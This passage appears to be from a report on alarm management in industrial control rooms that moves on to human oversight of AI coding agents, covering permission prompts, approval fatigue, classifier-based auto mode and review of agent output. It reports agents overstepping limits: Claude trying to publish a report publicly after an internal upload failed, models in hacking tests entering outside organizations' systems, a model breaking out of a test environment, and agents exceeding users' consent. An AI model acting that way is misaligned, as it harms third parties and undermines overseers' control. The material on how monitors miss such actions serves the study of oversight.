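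Other displays gave little warning. Chart recorders kept drawing the last valid measurements as flat lines, and there is no sign that any operator noticed. The control room also had no wall map of the grid, which might have shown the lines that were out of service. The control system still collected accurate readings, but operators would have had to search through many screens to find the important ones, and they didn't know they needed to.

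A neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a brief interruption on a shared line. Three major transmission lines later touched overgrown trees and shut off, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. When AEP called again at 15:19, a FirstEnergy operator replied that they had received no alarms and saw no problem. AEP then dismissed its own evidence as a "fluke". After worried calls from power stations, a FirstEnergy operator suggested the trouble was "somebody else's problem", adding, "but I'm not showing anything". No operator told the IT staff until 15:42 that nothing seemed to be updating.

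At 16:05 another line shut off, and the failures spread across an area with about 50 million people. The task force calculated that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line shut off.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames decisions by people and organizations. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines and had not given its operators simulator training for emergencies. Although working alarms would not have kept the trees away from the lines, they would have given the operators about an hour to respond after the first of the three lines failed, and a reason to believe the people who called them.

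At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, an indicator lamp worked as designed but misled the operators. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The lamp was lit while the valve's electromagnet had power and went out when the control system cut the power to close the valve, so it showed only the command to close and not the valve's position. Operators believed the valve was closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone shut another valve in the same line, and part of the reactor core melted.

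### Checking that the monitor is alive

On old alarm panels, a window could stay dark during an alarm because its bulb had burnt out. Operators could find dead bulbs by pressing a test button that was meant to light every window, but this didn't test the sensors or the wiring to them.

A heartbeat signal makes such checks automatic. The alarm software sends a signal every few seconds, and each signal resets a timer on separate equipment. If none arrives within, say, ten seconds, the timer sounds its own alarm. The grid standard in WECC's *TOP-010-1* requires companies that operate transmission systems to have a monitor that notifies their control-room operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that a stalled alarm processor should not also disable the monitor.

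A heartbeat may show only that a program is running. FirstEnergy's restarted computer passed its diagnostics even though it was producing no alarms, so a badly designed heartbeat could have kept signaling too. A better check sends an artificial reading beyond its limit every minute and confirms that the alarm reaches the operators' screens, though this can't show that the real sensors are accurate or that the alarm limits are right.

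Hill and colleagues require displays to indicate whether they are receiving live data. A moving symbol can do this, but FirstEnergy's flat charts show how easily people can miss that something has stopped moving. Losing the heartbeat signal should therefore sound an alarm in the control room, not just page the IT staff.

### Readings that are old or wrong

On a SCADA system, a failed link to a remote site can leave the last reading on the screen, where it looks like a steady, normal value. The system should record when each reading arrived and mark it as stale once it passes an age limit. That limit should depend on how fast the process can change. If a remote tank can fill by two percentage points a minute, a reading that is five minutes old may be ten points too low.

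Some remote sites save bandwidth by sending a reading only when it changes appreciably. Because silence is then normal, these sites also have to send a regular message to show that they are still connected. When a link fails, the display should mark the whole site as out of contact instead of showing 50 separate deviations. Marking old readings as stale doesn't reveal a stuck sensor, which keeps sending the same wrong value with a new timestamp.

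NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015) records that the team drafting the grid standard dropped separate requirements to show operators the quality of their real-time data. Grid companies have to cover this in their own procedures instead. Doing it well matters more for a company that adopts grey screens, because a stale reading shown in grey looks normal.

Independent measurements can expose a reading that is up to date but wrong. At Three Mile Island, a switch on the relief valve itself could have shown whether it had closed. A screen should show both the command and the measured position, and mark any disagreement that lasts longer than the valve needs to move. A disagreement doesn't show which instrument is right, though, and operators can explain it away. The temperature downstream of the relief valve was high during the accident, but operators were used to high readings there because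 of an earlier leak.

Mass balances are also limited by meter error. If 20 cubic metres a minute flow through the drum and one meter reads 1% too high, the error adds up to 12 cubic metres an hour, or three points of level. Designers have to set the display to ignore discrepancies caused by such errors, so it can also miss a small leak.

### Slow drift and unfamiliar numbers

A value can also drift for weeks without leaving its normal band. A display that calculates "normal" from recent data can make this worse. Suppose a tank's level rises by one point a day and the display compares it with the average of the past 24 hours. The average lags half a point behind the level, so the display never shows a larger deviation than that. After 28 days, the level has risen from 50% to 78%, just below the alarm limit.

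A trend graph can reveal the drift only if it covers enough time. This level rises by less than a tenth of a point in two hours, so a two-hour graph looks flat. Operators need graphs covering a month as well as an hour, and engineers should base the normal band on how the process ought to run, rather than let it follow the latest readings. Somebody still has to look at the long graph, because there is no particular moment at which an operator would notice a slow change.

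An operator who sees mostly grey symbols may also forget what normal running looks like. If nobody remembers that the outlet valve usually sits at 40%, the crew will struggle to recognize a bad reading when the band is wrong or the display fails. Operators should therefore be able to call up every normal value at any time. This is especially important because skilled crews, such as those in nuclear control rooms, look for information instead of waiting for a signal.

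Scheduled checks can keep that knowledge fresh. Once a shift, an operator might open the detailed screens, predict a few readings before revealing them and look into any surprises. Predicting a reading takes more thought than copying it into a log, but the exercise can still become mechanical, and it covers only the readings somebody has chosen. A check once a shift is also too infrequent to catch a failed monitor in time. At FirstEnergy, less than two hours passed between the last valid alarm and the start of the cascade, so such a check could easily have missed the failure. A test alarm every hour on the hour would have exposed it at 15:00, five minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

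## Measuring alarm load and deciding how much one person can supervise

A site that has reviewed its alarms and redesigned its screens still needs to know whether one operator can handle the remaining alarms. Most sites count the alarms at each operator's position and compare the totals with published targets. Counting is easy because the control system already logs every alarm, but the totals show only how often alarms interrupt operators, not whether operators respond correctly.

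### The usual targets

Emerson's *Alarm Management by the Numbers*, by Kim VanCamp, a member of ISA's alarm committee, lists typical targets for one operator position and the levels at which a site should take action:

| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Time in flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
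| Low-priority alarms | About 80% | Under 50% |
| Medium-priority alarms | About 15% | Over 25% |
| High-priority alarms | About 5% | Over 15% |

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day and two are 288, which engineers often round to 150 and 300. The IChemE Safety Centre attributes the targets for alarm rates and priorities to ISA, IEC and EEMUA, and the flood target to ISA and IEC. ISA has begun revising its standard, so a site should take its targets from the current edition rather than from an old report.

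The evidence behind the numbers is thin. exida's *Evaluating Alarm System Performance in a Multi-Operator Control Room* quotes the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, which justifies the rates by the time an operator needs to detect an alarm, diagnose the problem, respond and check the result. But VanCamp writes that the targets rest largely on the experience of the companies on the committees and need more research on human performance. VanCamp also calls the 80/15/5 split conventional wisdom.

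An operator's workload depends heavily on how long they spend on each alarm. If each alarm takes 49 seconds, the estimate from the simulator recordings, two alarms every ten minutes take up 16% of the operator's time. If each takes ten minutes, as the IChemE Safety Centre assumes, they take up 200%. A site can therefore meet the target and still overload its operators if many of its alarms need a long diagnosis.

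One of exida's customers limits the share of time operators spend on alarms instead. It treats 40% as normal, 10% as good and 4% as excellent. In a 12-hour shift, 10% is 72 minutes, enough for 88 alarms at 49 seconds each or seven at ten minutes each.

A site also has to count the alarms each operator hears. If three consoles share one horn, every operator has to check whether each new alarm is theirs, so counting only their own alarms underestimates their workload. exida recommends a different set of tones for each console.

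### What an average hides

Suppose an operator receives 144 alarms in a day, an average of one every ten minutes. If 100 of them arrive within half an hour, the operator gets about 33 per ten minutes during the flood and one every 32 minutes for the rest of the day. A site with one such flood a month spends only 0.07% of its time in flood, so it meets both targets even though the operator may have missed most of the important alarms.

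Monthly averages can make a disastrous day look tolerable. On the day of the Toledo accident, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the console averaged 254.5 alarms an hour, and 69% of the day's ten-minute periods were in flood, with more than ten alarms each. If the other 29 days of the month had matched the day before, with 9.5 alarms an hour and 0.7% of periods in flood, the monthly averages would have been 17.6 alarms an hour and 3% of periods in flood. Both miss the targets but are below Emerson's action levels of 18 an hour and 5%.

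The refinery's restart in July 2022 better showed how the console would perform under stress. The console averaged 31 alarms an hour that month and spent 13% of its time in flood. Startups disturb many units at once, so a site can learn more about its alarm system from one startup than from several quiet months.

Ohio Refining Company, the refinery's new owner, at first kept the monthly measure. Its June 2023 alarm policy required staff to analyse floods by the percentage of each month that the floods took up. The company introduced the daily flood analysis and the list of overloaded consoles in response to the CSB's June 2024 recommendation, which also called for it to use EEMUA's guidance on alarm rates after an upset.

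The new arrangement is better than a monthly average because quiet weeks can't offset an hour with too many alarms. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company also began an alarm rationalization that significantly improved the crude tower's console, although the CSB gives no figures. The CSB closed the recommendation in December 2024.

ISA-18.2 advises sites to record how many alarm floods they have, and each flood's duration, number of alarms and peak rate, but it sets no targets for these measures. ISA told the CSB that it intends to add targets. The CSB accepted this plan in May 2025 but left the recommendation open until ISA adds them (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2025).

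### Other routine checks

A list of the most frequent alarms shows where a small repair would help most. VanCamp notes that ten sources often produce about 80% of a system's alarms, and treats a top-ten share above 20% as a strong sign of nuisance alarms or misuse. The IChemE Safety Centre's target for that share is under 1%, which is hardly realistic for most consoles because at least 1,000 different alarms would have to sound to meet it.

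Sites should also look for "stale" alarms, which have stayed active for more than about 24 hours. ISA and IEC aim for fewer than five, and EEMUA for fewer than ten. Some come from idle equipment, such as a low-flow alarm on a standby pump, and others from equipment that needs repair. An operator who sees the same 30 alarms every day may not notice a new one among them.

Stale alarms are easy to undercount because the log records only when alarms start and stop. An alarm that starts on 28 August and clears on 5 October does not appear in September's log. VanCamp suggests sampling the list of active alarms at each workstation instead.

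The site should review suppressed alarms together with stale ones, because suppressing a stale alarm removes it from the count without fixing anything. The record for each suppressed alarm should show who suppressed it, why, and when it will return.

Someone should compare the alarm limits, priorities and delays in the running system with the approved ones, because a technician may widen a limit during a repair and forget to restore it. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) warns that even a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, or if nobody enforces the rules for making changes.

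### Meeting the targets and staying unsafe

If managers judge a team by its alarm counts, the quickest way for the team to lower them is often to change the alarms rather than the plant. This can happen without dishonesty, because each change may look like ordinary tidying, and rationalization itself involves deleting and downgrading alarms.

| Change | Improvement in the figures | How an auditor could check it |
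|---|---|---|
| Suppress an alarm that has been active for weeks | Fewer stale alarms | See whether anyone has repaired the fault |
| Relabel high-priority alarms as low | Priorities closer to 80/15/5 | Compare the new label with the recorded consequence and time available |
| Turn alarms into log entries | Lower alarm rate | Ask operators whether they used to act on them |
| Raise the drum's alarm limit from 80% to 90% | Fewer alarms | Compare the time left before the trip with the time needed |

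The last change would leave operators 5 minutes for a response that takes 12, but the monthly report would show only that the drum was producing fewer alarms.

ISA distinguishes monitoring, which measures the alarm system, from assessment, which compares the measurements with goals. An audit also examines the work practices behind the figures, such as how staff approve changes. ISA's report mostly leaves out the analysis of process data and operators' actions, but an auditor needs both to find an alarm that should have sounded and didn't.

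An auditor can start with the plant's records instead of the alarm log, listing every trip, relief valve opening and serious departure from safe limits in the past year. For each event, they check whether an alarm sounded, how much time it left to respond and what the operator did. An overfilled drum with no alarm beforehand would lead the auditor to a suppressed alarm or a limit set too high. If the plant has had few such events, the auditor can sample suppressed and downgraded alarms and ask operators what would happen if each condition occurred that night.

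### The fan-out formula

A quiet alarm system can still leave an operator with too much equipment to supervise. Robotics researchers have a simple way of estimating how many machines one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention, and interaction time is roughly how long a person needs to get it going again:

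*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

If a robot can work for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. While the first robot works, the operator has time to spend 4 minutes with each of five others.

Each of these robots needs the operator for 4 minutes in every 24, so six would leave the operator no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit is four robots, which would keep the operator busy 67% of the time, compared with 83% for five.

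Longer neglect times don't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets the operator ignore it for longer, but the robot may get less done. A more independent robot may need more elaborate instructions. If it works alone for 40 minutes but takes 10 minutes to instruct, the fan-out falls to five. Interaction time can also grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

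Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for the time a vehicle spends waiting for help:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the robots in the example wait 2 minutes for the first reason and 4 for the second, the fan-out drops from six to 20/(4 + 6) + 1 = 3. After noticing a problem, the operator also needs time to work out again what that vehicle was doing. Cummings and Mitchell count this time as part of interaction time, but could not measure it separately.

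They tested the correction with 12 people, most of them military personnel or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change the drones' plans when threats or targets changed. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the operators.

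The predicted capacity fell by 36% even with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes to avoid them, but its users spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also inferred that a person had missed a problem if a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing, so they could have counted someone who was silently working out what to do as unaware. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not a prediction of that number.

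### Applying workload limits to a control room

The fan-out formula assumes similar machines that work independently, so it fits a refinery poorly. Refinery units share steam, power and fuel, and each passes material to the next. Suppose an operator supervises six units that each need 4 minutes of attention, and a power dip upsets all six at once. The last unit waits 20 minutes for help. If it trips within 15 minutes, the operator reaches it too late, even though they could manage the same six units on an ordinary day.

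With a second operator and three units each, the longest wait would fall to 8 minutes if the two agree on who does what. Extra staff help much less in a severe alarm flood. At the peak on Toledo's night shift, two operators faced 281 alarms in ten minutes. Even if they had divided the alarms perfectly, each would have had about four seconds per alarm.

The best-supported workload limits in control rooms are based on alarms rather than the amount of equipment. In the experiments with working operators, alarms queued up when they arrived at 30 per ten minutes. The CSB quotes EEMUA as describing 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes after an upset as "hard to cope with". A fixed limit on control loops per operator would be less useful, because the same loops may need no attention for a week and then occupy the operator for an hour.

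A site has to assess routine work and upsets separately, as EEMUA does in its 2024 guide. For routine work, it can add up the time operators spend on alarms, planned changes, radio calls and paperwork, and keep the total below about 70% of their working time. For upsets, it can run the worst plausible disturbance on a simulator and time each response. If a response comes too late, the site needs another operator, fewer units per console or an automatic shutdown.

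### What American pipeline law requires

The US control room management rule requires each pipeline company to check the load on its own staff, but US law sets no maximum number of alarms or pipelines per operator. *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), from the federal pipeline safety regulator PHMSA, explains how the agency applies the rule to gas and hazardous liquid pipelines.

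PHMSA published the rule in December 2009, about eight months before the Marshall rupture, but companies originally had until February 2013 to carry out its procedures. PHMSA (2011) moved the deadline to October 2011 for shift-change procedures and fatigue training, and to August 2012 for alarm management and limits on working hours.

The eCFR's *Control room management* sets out the version of the rule for hazardous liquids, which covers anyone who monitors and controls a pipeline from a control room. Companies with SCADA systems must have a written alarm management plan. At least once a month, they must identify safety-related points with inhibited alarms, false alarms, or manual values left in place longer than the work required. At least once a year, they must verify the limits and descriptions of safety-related alarms and review whether the plan works. The monthly check makes it harder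 to meet a target by quietly suppressing alarms.

Companies must also review, at least once a year, how much work each operator receives and what kind, to make sure operators have time to analyse and react to alarms. The rule sensibly covers all of an operator's activity, since phone calls and paperwork compete with alarms for attention. But an annual review can miss a dangerous hour even more easily than a monthly average can, so a company should examine its busiest periods separately.

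To limit fatigue, companies must schedule shifts so that operators have enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep. They must also set maximum working hours, with exceptions for emergencies, and train operators and supervisors to recognize fatigue. Even with this time off, someone who has just switched to nights may sleep badly, which is one reason for the training.

The rule requires a record of each shift handover and a procedure specifying what information operators must exchange. Three successive shifts dealt with the rupture at Marshall, so a wrong explanation could pass from one to the next. In a good handover, the outgoing operator should distinguish what they have confirmed from what they only suspect, and say which checks remain to be done.

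The pipeline rule doesn't cover refineries, but Toledo had a similar problem. According to notes from the afternoon meeting, the plan was to lower the furnace temperature "to stabilize crude tower pressure". The night operator's handover instructions were instead to restart the pumparounds, which cool the tower by drawing off hot liquid and returning it cooler. The CSB concluded that effective guidance to the night shift could have prevented the accident. It cites industry advice to use standard log sheets and checklists for both normal and abnormal conditions. At Toledo, such a checklist would have needed to include the closed outlet on the absorber tower and any decisions from the meeting that nobody had yet carried out.

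## How people supervise AI agents today

Control-room operators supervise a process that mostly runs itself. People who give work to an AI agent can choose whether it works mostly on its own or asks them before each step. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, which made up nearly half of the agent actions sampled for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and the coding agent Claude Code, and benefits commercially if people give agents more freedom.

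### Approving each action or letting the agent run

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a company's website. The agent reads the code, edits files, runs tests and perhaps installs a software package. With permission prompts, it stops before any step that could change something, shows the programmer the command and waits for approval or rejection. The programmer is then in the loop. In the other common arrangement, the agent keeps working on its own and the programmer can interrupt at any time. The programmer is then on the loop, like the operator watching the drum.

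As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without manual approval, and they also interrupt it more often. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

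Anthropic takes the two trends together as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent actively. But someone who approves every step can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt, so they have less reason to interrupt. Users also interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32%, and interrupted in 17% because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. These data don't show how many mistakes users failed to interrupt.

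The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch easily. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people will watch an agent's commands for that long.

Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if the agent detects that something is unclear.

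### One dangerous command among the prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a test of how well permission prompts work. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study concerned their approvals. Only the text had changed, so approving the command had no effect.

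Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

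Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They caught six, which suggests that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, though the numbers are small.

The testers rejected about 17% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline in the vigilance experiments. The later rate is only slightly higher than the 3% of all prompts that people reject in ordinary use.

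The testers had none of their own code at risk and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do real damage. Someone whose own database was at stake might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands at work.

The decline during a session is more convincing because the setting was equally artificial throughout. But testers may have become more confident over time that the environment was harmless, and sessions with many prompts may have differed in other ways.

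### Prompts and plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe and approving them is correct, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. But many users also take steps to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let nearly any command run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

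Users are much more critical of plans, and reject 39% of them. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent sets out what it intends to do, and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to use their judgement.

Users might give plans more attention than prompts because a plan usually comes once in a task, while prompts can come dozens of times. Users also know well what they want done and can check a plan against it, whereas judging a command may require technical knowledge they lack. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

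However, the 39% measures something different from the 13.6%. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and nobody hid a dangerous step in the plans to see how many users would find it. An agent can also run into problems its plan didn't cover. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated classifier blocked it. Even a user who had studied the plan carefully might not have foreseen that attempt.

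### A classifier in place of the person

Claude Code's "auto mode" leaves approvals to this classifier. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would also become the default in most Claude apps. So users of these products will see far fewer permission prompts than the testers did.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode. Actions that only read information went ahead without review, as did edits inside the project folder, which the user could inspect later. Most other actions went to a classifier. Its first stage gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. A second stage reasoned through only the actions the first had flagged. The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so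 the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved.

The second stage reduced false alarms but missed more real problems. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

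The trade-off is the same as with an alarm limit, but a false block is less disruptive than a false alarm because nobody has to answer each one. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it will correctly block 89 and wrongly block about 400, so only about 18% of its blocks will be justified. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the system calls the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By then, the user may have lost track of what the agent was doing.

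Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model rated 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

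Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This makes sense only if the reviewer examines each action more carefully than most of the testers did.

### Reviewing the finished work

Supervising an agent involves more than approving its actions, because an agent can take only safe steps and still produce the wrong result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result.

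The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. They skimmed summaries, treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they knew little about. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations to the volume of work rather than laziness. One developer, however, read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

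The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so developers may now have more reason to watch them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that shows what can happen when people rely on passing tests. In it, 36 programmers were each given six short tasks and an agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them in the other two despite containing a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

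In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error because the total should be zero, whereas rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

The programmers fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%), although they usually tried to check the code:

| What happened | Tasks |
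|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were too general, such as asking the agent to review its own code without saying what to look for.

The programmers' confidence ratings were little help in identifying the failures. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), the programmer rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programmers spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 6 on the others, although dealing with a defect also takes time. Success rose from 17% among beginner programmers to 57% among advanced ones, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

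A visible failure seemed to make programmers more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for task difficulty. But the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

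Another reason for caution is that chance may account for part of the gap. Programmers who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent defects. If the effect of a failure had worn off, the six people should have returned to about that level and fixed about four of the 11, but they fixed only one.

Showing people their results may help more. After the first three tasks, the researchers told the programmers which of their solutions were correct, and their success rate with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Every group received this feedback, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

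### Finding out months later

Sometimes nobody supervises an agent closely enough to notice a problem. In 2026, Claude models being tested on their hacking skills entered outside organizations' real systems because the test environments had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of three such incidents to April.

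Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after another AI company, OpenAI, disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It identified the three incidents the next day, and reviewed 141,006 test runs in all. It managed to reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

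The search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August among test runs the search had overlooked, while assembling records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. According to its September 2026 account, Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged ones.

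Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person who understood what was happening could have had hours to intervene. The transcripts recorded the agents' actions but, like entries in a control-room log, didn't alert anyone. As at FirstEnergy and Marshall, the information that should have prompted a closer look came from outside.

### What the law and international guidance ask for

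Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the article requires that people be able to disregard and override the system's output. Dhanorkar and colleagues add that overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and detect anomalies.

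These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley says that regulation took effect on 27 July. According to another law firm, Garrigues, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent may fall outside both categories.

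Giving supervisors the power to override an agent is much easier than helping them detect anomalies. Every tester in the permission-prompt study could have rejected the dangerous command, but 86% approved it.

The Singapore Consensus treats approval fatigue as a weakness of approval prompts. As people get used to confirming an agent's actions, they begin to approve them without scrutiny, and the prompts no longer work as a check. Bengio and colleagues also cite research that anticipates attackers deliberately wearing reviewers down in this way, and they consider it impossible for people to approve every action as agents carry out longer sequences of actions.

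They recommend asking for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's guidance, which they cite, lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator agent similarly asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

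The Singapore Consensus also recommends "graduated autonomy", in which organizations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This would let people focus their attention where it is most needed, but it depends on a trustworthy record of the agent's failures. Until late July 2026, Anthropic's record of its hacking tests would have shown none of the four incidents, though the first had happened six months earlier.

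## Applying control-room design to the supervision of AI agents

Suppose a company asks one person to supervise 20 AI agents that update software, write to suppliers and tidy up databases. Few people attempt this today. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three at once, and only one described running as many as 20, on small, isolated jobs. Even at these numbers, developers missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer. A control-room designer would start with how many alerts the person can handle and work backwards.

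### An alert budget for 20 agents

Suppose each of 20 agents takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as deleting files, sending messages or changing a live system. Together they take 600 an hour, or 100 every ten minutes, so a supervisor who checked them all would have six seconds for each. Under the usual control-room target of one or two alarms every ten minutes, the supervisor would see only 1% to 2% of the actions, and an automatic filter would have to select them.

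Suppose also that 0.5% of the actions are harmful and that the filter catches 89% of those, as Claude Code's classifier did in the permission-prompt study. The person's workload then depends mostly on how often the filter flags harmless actions:

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts per ten minutes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| False alerts per ten minutes | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| All alerts per ten minutes | 1.4 | 5.4 |
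| Share of alerts that are real | 31% | 8% |
| Longest average time per alert | 4.9 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

The last row assumes that alerts should take up no more than 70% of the person's time. In both cases the filter misses one harmful action about every three hours.

These rates are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on the filter. In Anthropic's early tests on its employees' work, a filter blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. At those rates, the person would get 0.8 alerts every ten minutes, half of them real, and the filter would miss a harmful action about every two hours.

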